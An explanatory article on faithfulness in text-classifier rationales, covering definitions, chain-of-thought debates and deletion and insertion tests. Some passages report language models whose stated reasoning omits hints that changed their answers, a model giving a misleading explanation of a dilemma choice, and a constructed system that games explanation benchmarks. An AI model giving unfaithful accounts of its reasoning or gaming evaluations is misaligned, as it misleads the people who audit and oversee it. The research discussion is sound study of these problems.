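# Faithful rationale generation for text classifiers

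## Text classifiers and the kinds of rationale

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include a spam filter, which has two labels, a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and one that marks short exam answers from 0 to 3. A rationale is a stated reason for the label. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of such reasons, frames the task as answering why a text received its label. Some classifiers output a rationale along with the label. For others, a second program writes the rationale afterwards, and that rationale may have little to do with how the classifier reached its label.

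People want such reasons wherever a label has consequences for somebody. In exam marking, a score alone doesn't show students which part of an answer fell short, and teachers want something they can check. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) describes AERA Chat, a system that gives teachers a written rationale with each score so that they can inspect and criticise it. In content moderation, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote a post, stop payments or suspend an account. The statement must include the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision" and, where applicable, the use of automated means. On a plain reading, this means the actual grounds for the decision, not just grounds that could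 have justified it. The duty has covered online platforms of every size since February 2024, as *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) notes, and the European Commission keeps a public database of the statements. According to the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels, and the platforms reversed 30% of those. Safety filters on AI systems are often classifiers too. They screen users' requests or chatbots' replies for content such as instructions for making a weapon, and an engineer who reviews a blocked chemistry lesson needs to know whether the filter reacted to a real danger or just to the word "explosive".

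### From text to label

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, set the task out as follows. The input is a text x. The possible labels form a fixed set, such as {positive, negative} for film reviews. A probabilistic classifier computes a probability P(k | x) for every label k in the set. These probabilities add up to 1, and the output y is the label with the highest one:

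y = argmax_k P(k | x)

Programmers can write a text classifier's rules by hand, but usually a learning algorithm fits the classifier to a training set, a large number of texts that people have labelled.

The textbook's worked example uses logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Six numbers stand for a film review, among them its count of positive words (3), its count of negative words (2) and the logarithm of its length (4.19). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and gets a total z. It then turns z into a probability:

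P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With the textbook's illustrative weights, z is 0.833 and the probability is 0.70, so the label is "positive".

Anyone can read the reasons for this label from the arithmetic. The positive words add 7.5 to z, the negative words subtract 10, and the length of the review adds 2.93. Without the length term, z drops to −2.1, the probability drops to 0.11, and the label changes to "negative". A person defending the label "positive" would point to the reviewer's praise for the cast and the music, and would probably not mention the length.

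Most classifiers in use today can't be analyzed this way. Many are encoders, neural networks that turn a text into a long list of numbers. BERT is the best known. A small final layer converts the list into label probabilities. This layer computes much the same sum as in the film-review example, but its inputs are unnamed features that the network learned during training. The other common method is to give a large language model a list of labels and ask it to choose one. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model prompted in this way may be unable to explain its choice.

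Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared encoders trained for the task with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks. The encoders matched and often beat the language models, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost and delay. Stronger language models have come out since, so the accuracy result may no longer hold. A more important difference for rationales is that an encoder gives a probability for every label, while the commercial interface to a language model typically returns only the label, or a likelihood figure that isn't comparable from one version to the next. Several tests of rationales alter the text and measure how much the label's probability changes, so nobody can run them without that probability.

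### Two classifiers that agree

Consider an invented biology question: how does a plant get what it needs for photosynthesis? The marking scheme runs from 0 to 3, with one point for each of three key elements: the roots take in water, carbon dioxide enters through the leaves, and chlorophyll absorbs light. An equally invented student writes:

> The roots take up water from the soil and it goes up the stem to the leaves. The chlorophyll in the leaves catches the sunlight. The plant also needs air to live.

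Classifier A detects the key elements. It finds water and light but doesn't count "needs air" as a mention of carbon dioxide entering the leaves. Its probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 points are 0.02, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.08, so it outputs 2.

Classifier B has learned from its training set that longer answers score higher. This answer has 32 words, and most training answers of about that length got 2 points. B's probabilities are 0.05, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.20, so it outputs 2 as well.

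Suppose somebody attaches this rationale to the mark: "The answer covers water and light but never mentions carbon dioxide." This is a fair account of how classifier A reached the mark. It is wrong for classifier B, because water and light played no part, and 32 words about football would have earned the same 2 points. Yet the sentence is equally true of the student's answer in both cases, and a teacher would find it equally convincing. Researchers call a rationale plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the label, so this rationale is plausible but unfaithful for classifier B.

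Classifier B is exaggerated, but there is some reason to think that real classifiers resemble it. In *Distilling ChatGPT for Explainable Automated Student Answer Assessment*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2023) trained a marking classifier on real science and biology answers, first with the answers alone and then with the question, the key elements and the marking rubric added to the input. The extra material didn't help. Quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the human marks, corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more heavily, went from 81.61 to 81.14 (out of 100). Li and colleagues suspect that the classifier may rely on spurious features of the answers and not check them against the key elements. The result is suggestive at most, since a classifier with enough marked answers could learn the key elements from the marks alone. A high kappa can't show which of these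 the classifier is doing, because a classifier that tracks length will also agree with the examiners often if good answers tend to be long.

### Words from the text, or new sentences

An extractive rationale is a subset of the input's words or sentences. For the plant answer it might be "roots take up water" and "chlorophyll in the leaves catches the sunlight". Wiegreffe and Marasović call such selections highlights, and trace the term "extractive rationale" to work by Lei and colleagues. Lei and colleagues wanted the selection to be short, coherent, and sufficient, meaning that a model can predict the label from the selected words alone. Some researchers would rather drop the word "rationale" because it suggests a human-like intention behind a program's output, but the term remains in use.

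A free-text rationale is an explanation in new sentences, and it can bring in things that the input leaves out. The plant answer lost a point for leaving out carbon dioxide, so there are no words to highlight. Wiegreffe and Marasović give a similar case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one sentence a race dog is running on a track, in the other it is running around its yard, and the label is "contradiction". Highlighting "track" and "yard" picks out the relevant words, but the step that connects them is in neither sentence. A human annotator supplied it: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, conclude more generally that extractive rationales "necessarily fall short" on tasks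 that need knowledge of the world.

Free-text rationales have their own weakness, in that they can hide a classifier's mistake. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up moderation decision. A user praises the barbecue at a new restaurant, adding a mild swear word for emphasis, and the classifier outputs "remove". The free-text rationale is that the comment contains the swear word, which is a personal attack, and a reader who sees only this has no grounds to object. The extractive rationale is the sentence about the barbecue, which makes the mistake obvious. The example somewhat overstates the difference, since a free-text rationale can also quote the input. The exam rationales that Li and colleagues collected routinely quote the student's words next to the key element they are supposed to match.

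### The classifier's own reasons, or another model's

A rationale can come from the classifier itself or from a separate model. In *Interpreting Neural Networks for and with Natural Language*, Wiegreffe (2022) notes that most of the literature makes a similar distinction, between explanations that derive directly from the prediction process and post-hoc ones that an external mechanism generates. She also finds the distinction unclear. Attention weights, for example, are numbers inside a network that govern how much each word draws on the others. They are part of the computation that produces the label, but someone still has to extract and combine them to get an explanation.

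An encoder with a classification layer outputs only probabilities, so if classifiers A and B are of this type, any free-text rationale for their marks has to come from another model. A language model can output a label and a free-text rationale together, so the rationale at least comes from the same network as the label.

Separate explainers differ in how much access they have to the classifier. *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes LIME, a widely used method that approximates the classifier's behaviour around a single text with a simpler, interpretable model. LIME returns a list of weighted words. For a fake-news detector, each weight indicates how strongly the word pushed the text towards "fake". A language model given only the text and the classifier's label has no access to the classifier itself.

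### Four arrangements

The arrow notation for these set-ups comes from Li and colleagues, who used it for AERA, their system for marking student answers and giving reasons for the marks. X is the input text, Y the label and R the rationale. A model takes what is left of the arrow as input and outputs what is right of it, so a plain classifier is X→Y. Adding rationales gives four distinct arrangements, and the plant answer can illustrate all of them.

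| Arrangement | Order of events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Select, then predict | One model picks words from the text; another receives only those words and outputs the label | "roots take up water", "chlorophyll in the leaves catches the sunlight" → 2 points |
| XY→R | A model receives the text and the label, and writes the rationale | Answer + "2 points" → "It covers water and light but never mentions carbon dioxide." |
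| X→YR | One model outputs the label, then the rationale | Answer → "2 points. It covers water and light but never mentions carbon dioxide." |
| X→R→Y | A model writes the rationale, and the label comes after it | Answer → "It covers water and light but never mentions carbon dioxide. 2 points." |

All three free-text arrangements can produce the same sentence, so a reader can't tell from the wording which one was used. The arrangements differ in which part could have influenced which.

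In XY→R, or conditioned generation, the model writes a rationale for a label it did not choose, which may come from a classifier or a human examiner. If classifier A and classifier B both output 2 for a text, the model receives the same input. One advantage is that the model doesn't have to do the marking. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) found that large language models struggled to score essays directly but wrote good rationales when given the precise scores.

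A model that works as X→YR chooses the label itself and outputs it before the rationale. Language models generate text from left to right, so the written rationale can't have influenced the label. Elbakian and Carton call this order predict-then-explain. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith write it as I→OR, for input, output and rationale, and call such models self-rationalizing. The term "joint model" covers any single model that outputs both label and rationale, in either order.

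In the reverse order, X→R→Y (explain-then-predict), the rationale comes before the label and can affect it. The best-known form is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. A stricter form uses two models, and the one that outputs the label receives the rationale and not the original text. This resembles select-then-predict, with new sentences in place of selected words, but the new sentences often leave out information that the second model needs. Wiegreffe and colleagues give the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, and the second model has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question. On a set of such commonsense questions with human-written rationales, a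 model that received the rationale and the answer choices was right 84.84% of the time, compared with 90.42% for one that also received the question. The gap was only about one point on a language inference dataset (97.67% compared with 98.72%), probably because the annotators there had instructions to write rationales that made sense on their own.

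## What it means for a rationale to be faithful

Whether a rationale is faithful depends on how the classifier reached the label, which readers can't determine from the rationale's wording alone. Later work often takes its definitions of faithfulness and plausibility from the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The two properties are easy to confuse. A reader usually sees only the text, the label and the rationale, and can judge only plausibility from those.

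For classifier B, which marks by length, the rationale "The answer names two of the three elements" is plausible but unfaithful. It is also true of the student's answer, it applies the marking scheme properly, and 2 is the correct mark, so none of these things can make a rationale faithful. Here is how it compares with two other rationales for the same mark:

| Rationale for classifier B's mark | Convinces a teacher? | True of the answer? | Applies the marking scheme? | Faithful to B? |
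|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer names two of the three elements." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The answer has 32 words, and answers of that length usually get 2 points." | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The answer names water and carbon dioxide." | Only one who hasn't read the answer | No | Yes | No |

The third and fourth columns are both forms of grounding, which is agreement between a rationale and the input text or the rubric.

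Faithfulness is also separate from the correctness of the label. Suppose another student covers water and light and adds that carbon dioxide enters "through the stomata", the pores of a leaf. An examiner gives 3. Classifier A doesn't connect stomata with leaves and outputs 2. The faithful rationale is "no mention of carbon dioxide entering the leaves". It misdescribes the answer and supports the wrong mark, but it shows the developer what to fix. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a classifier of European Court of Human Rights cases with an added term meant to reduce stereotyping. Classification performance stayed the same, but the word-level explanations got worse on one test of faithfulness in all five training runs.

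Jacovi and Goldberg draw some strict rules from all this. A test of faithfulness shouldn't use the correct labels, because people need explanations of wrong predictions too. Nor should it ask people whether an explanation looks right: if they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. (This is a little too strong. A developer who can read the weights of a simple classifier may still want to check a short rationale written for somebody else.)

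They also reject the idea that an explanation is faithful if it helps people make better decisions. As a counterexample, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

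Without human judges, researchers have to infer faithfulness from how a model behaves. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests in use and found that they rely on three assumptions. They present these assumptions as the field's working definition, without endorsing them.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method would then be unfaithful if it gave different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to mimic another model's predictions while giving different explanations. But two programs that add two-digit numbers can always give the same answer and still work differently. One might add digit by digit and carry, while the other looks up the sum in a table of all 8,100 pairs. So when two models agree and their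 explanations differ, both explanations may be right.

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method would therefore fail if it gave different explanations for similar texts with similar labels. Suppose the plant answer had "Carbon dioxide gets in through the leaves" in place of the sentence about chlorophyll, and the rest of the text stayed the same. Classifier A would give the same mark, but the 2 points would now be for water and carbon dioxide. A method that gave the same explanation for both answers would pass the test, but one of its explanations would be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such tests are hard to apply to text because they rely on tiny changes to the input, and text can only change by a whole character or word.

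The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps, which give every word a score, rely on it, as do tests that delete the top-scoring words and measure the effect on the label. The assumption can fail when the input repeats itself. If a student mentions twice that the roots take in water, deleting either mention leaves classifier A's mark unchanged, but deleting both lowers it by a point, so each mention looks irrelevant when tested alone. Jacovi and Goldberg call the criticism of this assumption justified. Some later methods drop the assumption, such as the one in *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which measures how parts of the input interact.

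These objections don't make the tests useless, but a failed test may be evidence against the test's assumption rather than against the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that verdicts on faithfulness still vary across tasks and models because nobody can observe the decision process directly and each test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

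### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive because the search will nearly always succeed. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information about the process it describes and is bound to diverge from it on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and for which kinds of input. For example, a marker might count key elements in answers of up to 100 words and grade longer answers by length. Rationales about key elements would then be faithful only for the short answers, and simply calling them "unfaithful" would leave out this useful information.

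Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition to others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has one for methods that score parts of the input. It is relative to a family of interventions I, such as deleting one sentence, and a tolerance ξ. A method is faithful to a model if, for every intervention in I,

|predicted effect − observed effect| ≤ ξ

and if the model's training covered altered inputs of that kind. Suppose a method predicts that deleting the chlorophyll sentence will lower classifier A's probability for 2 points by 0.60, and the actual drop is 0.65. The method passes for this sentence if ξ is 0.1 and fails if ξ is 0.01. The training condition is there because a text with a hole in it may look like nothing the model has met before, in which case the probability may drop simply because the text is odd.

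*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that any check of an explanation must at least be able to refute it. It cites earlier work on explanation methods whose output stays the same when the model's weights are randomised. Such methods can't be explaining anything about the model. Conditioned generation has a similar problem, since the model writing the rationale gets the same input whenever two classifiers give a text the same label.

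### Faithful to what?

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "faithful", since a rationale can be faithful to the classifier's computation, to the input text, or to a rubric or policy. For example, a moderation classifier that removes any comment containing the word "idiot" might remove "Dave, you're an idiot" with the rationale that the comment insults another user, which the rules forbid. This rationale is faithful to the comment and the rules but not to the computation, because the classifier would also have removed "I felt like an idiot". Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithful" only for agreement with the computation.

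Papers that define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's reasoning process don't always keep to that definition. *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* (Lyu, 2024) uses it, but then labels one worked solution to a maths problem "unfaithful" because the answer doesn't follow from the written steps. This mismatch between two pieces of text is decent evidence that the steps didn't produce the answer, but we can't conclude from a match that they did, since a model can write steps that lead to an answer it already had.

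A method borrowed from other work can also end up testing something other than faithfulness. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction but takes its checking procedure from work on factual accuracy, which splits a text into single claims and verifies each against a source. What this procedure tests depends on the source. Checking the claim "the memory score drove this prediction" against the model's behaviour with that score removed would test faithfulness, while checking it against the patient's file would test grounding.

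The slide towards rubrics is probably the most consequential, because it can make a standard of good reasoning part of the definition of faithfulness. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires a faithful explanation to reflect the model's decision process and also to be "procedurally correct", meaning that it respects standards such as logic or legal constraints. By that definition, no rationale for classifier B could be faithful, because the true one, about length, describes a bad way to mark. Yet that is the rationale a school would most need to see, so the definition works better without the soundness requirement. In their revision, Barez and colleagues (2026) concede that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they still list it among criteria they call jointly necessary.

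### The argument that chain of thought is not explainability

That paper is mainly about chain of thought. When a language model writes out its reasoning before classifying a text, the steps look like a rationale, and many researchers treat them as one. Palikhe and colleagues, for instance, list chain-of-thought prompting among the methods that improve transparency by exposing intermediate reasoning. Barez and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat the steps as a rationale, and their argument has roughly four premises.

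1. A chain explains an answer only if it is faithful to the computation behind it.
2. Chains often aren't.
3. The cause lies partly in how language models are built, so better models won't necessarily fix it.
4. People rely on chains anyway, and reading a chain is often not enough to tell whether it is faithful.

The revised paper defines faithfulness using the idea of a causal abstraction, a simplified description that gets the important causes and their relations right. Besides soundness, it has three criteria. First, the steps must be causally relevant. If replacing "the answer covers light" with its negation leaves the mark at 2, that step fails the criterion. Second, the conclusion must depend on the steps and not on something else, such as a note in the prompt that the teacher would give this answer 2. Third, the chain must be complete, which means disclosing every critical cause but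 not every internal operation. The requirement is reasonable for anyone who wants to know why a classifier chose a label. It is less obviously right for a doctor who wants an argument to check against a textbook. Barez and colleagues discuss this use and consider it risky, because a good textbook argument can hide a systematic error.

The evidence that chains of thought can be unfaithful comes from experiments such as those in which a hint changes a model's answer but the chain never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omission shows only that the chain is incomplete. They argue that a few sentences can't include everything in a large parallel computation, and that what they do include may still be accurate. They also found that a hint could affect the answer partly through the chain even when the chain never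 mentioned it. Their objection to the tests is fair, and they don't claim that all chains are faithful. But it is weaker when the omitted factor decided the label. For example, a rationale for classifier B that discusses water and light but omits length gives the wrong reasons for the label.

Barez and colleagues attribute unfaithfulness to the fact that language models process information along many routes at once, while a chain of thought is a single line of text. When asked for 36 + 59, one model combined a rough lookup ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with exact calculation of the digits, but then described the schoolbook method of carrying. Models may also have several routes to the same answer, so deleting a step from the chain may not change the answer. Barez and colleagues admit that much of this evidence comes from smaller models. Their argument from parallel processing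 is also weaker than it first looks, because such processing rules out a full transcript, which their own definition of faithfulness doesn't require.

To show that people rely on chains of thought, one study used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on the topic by their claims. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher among medical papers, at 14 of 35. Some of the medical and legal systems the study discusses were called interpretable because their reasoning followed clinical guidelines or cited relevant legal documents, both of which are forms of grounding.

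The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. Barez and colleagues hold that a chain of thought isn't enough on its own and needs separate verification, but they are happy for people to keep using chains of thought to communicate with models and monitor them.

### Partial explanations that predict behaviour

People want explanations that help them predict what a classifier will do with other texts. A rationale that lets them do this has conveyed something true about the classifier, however much it leaves out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) adopt this principle in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would answer for a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without.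 The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the second model's accuracy without them and perfect accuracy.

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out a different kind of usefulness. Their punctuation example is about whether users do their own task better, while the task here is to predict the model's behavior. They list a version of this prediction task among the existing tests of faithfulness, and Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, describe such prediction as a special case of faithfulness.

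Mayne and colleagues also tested whether explanations still help predict a model's behavior when they come from a different model that gave the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap and the substitutes closed 31.7%. Across the five families, the advantage of a model's own explanation was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. They take that margin as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems fair. But most of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the one being predicted. Perhaps the models decide in similar ways, or perhaps any sensible explanation helps. Either way, good prediction doesn't establish that a rationale describes the process behind a label.

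Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

The result depends heavily on which texts the predictor is given. If a teacher believes that classifier B counts key elements and adds a sentence about carbon dioxide to the plant answer, the teacher will expect a higher mark and may well get one, because the answer is now longer. But if the whole answer is replaced with 32 words about football, the teacher's prediction fails completely. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of comparison cases decides whether the test is valid, and that an average may not be enough where safety is at stake. An average may also not be enough for a student appealing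 against a single mark.

### Two classifiers that always agree

All of these definitions are hard to apply to two classifiers that never disagree. Suppose classifier A detects key elements in an answer and adds a point for each, while classifier T looks the answer up in a table of the marks A gives to every possible answer of up to 200 words. No real computer could hold the table, but the number of such answers is finite, so T is possible in principle. A and T give the same mark to every such answer, so any edit changes both marks in the same way. Must a faithful rationale for A differ from one for T?

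Under the model assumption, two models that always give the same outputs must not have different explanations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) makes this a formal requirement, called implementation invariance, for methods that score parts of the input. Two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get identical scores, because the scores assign credit for the output to the input, regardless of how the network was built. *Explaining Explanations* defends the rule by arguing that a method without it may pick up unimportant details of a network's structure. The rule is a choice, though, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that one could equally consider methods that depend on the implementation.

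If faithfulness means getting the internal causes right, as Barez and colleagues hold, the rationales can differ. "The answer covers water and light" corresponds to steps inside A. An engineer could switch off the water detector and watch the mark drop. T has no water detector and only looks up the entry for this text, which is 2. The entry is 2 because A once detected water and light, but that explains how the table was written rather than what T does when a student hands in an answer.

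The answer therefore depends on what the rationale claims. "The mark would be lower without the sentence about water" describes how the mark depends on the text, and is true of both A and T. "The classifier detected water and added a point" describes internal steps, and is true only of A. The two classifiers give the same mark after any edit to the text, but changing their internals can reveal the difference. A student who wants to know what would have earned another point needs only the claim about the text. A developer who wants the classifier to start accepting "air" for carbon dioxide needs to know about its internals, because this means changing one detector in A but rewriting an enormous number of entries in T.

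Classifiers A and B are an easier case. They agree on the plant answer but would disagree about the 32 words on football, so a rationale about water and light is unfaithful to B on either reading. Nobody can test a classifier on every text, and two classifiers that agree on a whole test set may still differ as much as A and B do.

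## How faithfulness is tested

A faithfulness test makes a few chosen changes and checks whether their effect on the label matches what the rationale implies. The most common tests delete words from the text. Others insert words, have a reader predict the label, or alter the numbers inside the network. Each test accepts some unfaithful rationales, and examples are usually easy to construct.

### Deleting the rationale, or everything else

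The standard deletion scores come from ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for extractive rationales. Let x be the text, r the rationale, and x∖r the text with the rationale deleted. Let m(x)_j be the probability that the classifier gives to j, the label it chose for the full text. Then:

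sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. It gives 0.80 when shown only the rationale, "a wonderful cast", and 0.30 when shown the review without those words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the original probability. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the probability drops when those words are removed. Either score can be negative. If the rest of the review complains about the plot, the rationale alone might get 0.95, and sufficiency would be −0.05.

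A rationale consisting of the whole text would have a perfect sufficiency of 0, so tests have to control length. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also score randomly chosen words for comparison. On film reviews, LIME's words had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, while random words had 0.058 and 0.330. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked, but their comprehensiveness was only 0.129, which is roughly what one would expect if plausibility and faithfulness are different.

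Good scores show that the label's probability depends on the highlighted words being there, but they don't show why. For example, classifier B marks by length, and a rationale for its decision might highlight the first two sentences of the plant answer, about water and light, which contain 25 of the 32 words. With only those sentences as input, the answer is nearly as long as before, so B might still give 2 points a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the full answer. With only the other seven words, the probability might fall to 0.05. Sufficiency would then be 0.05 and comprehensiveness 0.45. These scores look excellent, yet the rationale wrongly suggests that B's decision depends on the mentions of water and light. The comparison with random words would reveal the problem here, because any other 25 words from the answer would score just as well.

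Bad scores aren't conclusive either, since deleting a real reason may have no effect if the text repeats it elsewhere.

### Cut-up texts

Both scores depend on a classifier's output for fragments such as "wonderful cast the music", and its probabilities may drop just because these fragments are unlike its training data. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this to get excellent scores without improving the rationales.

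They trained a second network to recognise whether a text was an original, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale removed. Originals went to the real classifier as usual. For a lone rationale, the program set the label's probability to 1, and for a text without its rationale it set the probability to 0. On film reviews the labels stayed the same, as did the rationales, but the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Random words did well too. With the trick they had a comprehensiveness of 0.65, while LIME's words had 0.38 without it. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which is worth knowing when comparing their numbers with ERASER's.)

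Nobody is likely to build such a program by accident, but the experiment shows that two systems can behave identically on every normal text and still get very different scores, because the scores come entirely from texts that no user would send. Ranking rationale methods on one fixed classifier is safer than comparing classifiers, since the classifier's odd behaviour is then the same for every method, though some methods may still cut the text into odder pieces than others.

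One remedy is to train the classifier on texts with words removed as well as on full texts, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. This helps if the developer does it before deployment. Retraining an existing classifier for the test is less satisfactory because it produces a different model from the one that needed explaining, as Hsia and colleagues point out.

### What sufficiency captures

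Even without tricks, sufficiency may not measure what its name implies. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025), Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested whether a good (low) sufficiency score identifies an informative rationale. They used rationales marked by people, six datasets (including film reviews, hate speech and language inference) and four small language models, including BERT. They reasoned that if low scores meant informative rationales, texts with low scores should be easier to classify, and training a model to attend to the rationale should help most where scores were low.

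The models usually did better on the 10% of texts with the highest scores, where the rationale alone was supposedly inadequate, than on the 10% with the lowest. For BERT the difference was 62 percentage points on one task and 15 on another. ModernBERT, a newer relative, showed hardly any difference on one task and did slightly worse on the high-scoring texts on the other.

Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the words outside the rationale, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". In one of their examples, the classifier gives the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone a higher probability of being positive than it gives the whole sentence, so the other words must lower that probability. A score near zero means that the surrounding words have little net effect. They might be irrelevant, or contain praise and complaints that cancel out.

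The renaming seems right, but part of the evidence for it probably follows from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues measured the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses the probability of the label that the classifier chose. The correct label's probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it started above 0.5, which means the classifier was right about the full text. High scores would therefore go with correct answers to some extent, whatever the rationales were like. This objection doesn't affect the simpler point that sufficiency is a difference between two probabilities and the surrounding words affect one of them.

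### Inserting a word

Deletion tests don't work directly on free-text rationales, because their sentences aren't part of the input. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead inserted words into the input. If an insertion changes the label and the new rationale doesn't mention the inserted word, the rationale fails the test.

In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model's label was "neutral", meaning that the second sentence might or might not be true. Changing "suit" to "blue suit" changed the label to "contradiction", which is reasonable. But the new rationale was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention blue.

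To find such words, Atanasova and colleagues trained a network to propose insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. They tested models built on T5, a small language model by today's standards, on three datasets with human-written rationales. Counting both kinds of insertion, they found failures for up to 37% of test items on language inference, 59% on commonsense questions and 52% on a task of spotting which of two sentences is absurd. These percentages depend on how hard one searches, and each failure concerns the rationale for the altered text rather than the original text, so they don't estimate how many rationales are unfaithful in general.

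A failure is fairly good evidence that the rationale omits something important, but not quite proof, because the new word may have changed the label by making the model rely on another part of the text, which the rationale may describe correctly. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is rare.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence about faithfulness than failing it. Suppose that adding "slowly" to a student's answer makes it just long enough for classifier B to raise the mark. The rationale "The word 'slowly' shows that the student understands the process" passes because it mentions the word, although B would also have raised the mark if the added word had been "purple". A rationale generator could even get a perfect score by simply repeating the entire input every time, without explaining any of the classifier's decisions.

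Atanasova and colleagues also devised a rough equivalent of sufficiency for free text. They turn the rationale's reasons into a new input and check whether the label stays the same. One model labelled a pair of sentences about people outside a building "neutral", with the rationale "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a pair, it predicted that the second follows from the first, so the stated reason led to a different label. Between 8% and 10% of rationales failed this test on language inference, where the researchers could construct a new input for fewer than half of the items, and between 23% and 40% failed on the absurd sentences.

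An unfaithful rationale can easily pass this test too. A classifier might output "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "sleeping". Given "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is sleeping", the rationale might be that somebody playing a guitar isn't sleeping. The new input would still contain "sleeping", so the label would stay the same and the rationale would pass, even though the classifier never compared the two sentences.

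*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a more recent variant, in which the experimenter adds text and checks whether the model's choice changes. It also includes control insertions, one of them matched for length. The plant answer needs this length-matched control because an added sentence about carbon dioxide may raise the mark from both A and B, while an equally long one about football should raise only B's.

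### Correlating mentions with effects

Repeating the whole input works because the insertion test never penalises a rationale for mentioning irrelevant words. To address this, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which checks whether rationales mention inserted words more often when those words have a large effect on the prediction. Rationales that always repeat the whole input mention important and unimportant words equally often, so they get no credit.

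To measure the effect of a word, the CCT compares the label probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the insertion, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ_k |P(k) − Q(k)|

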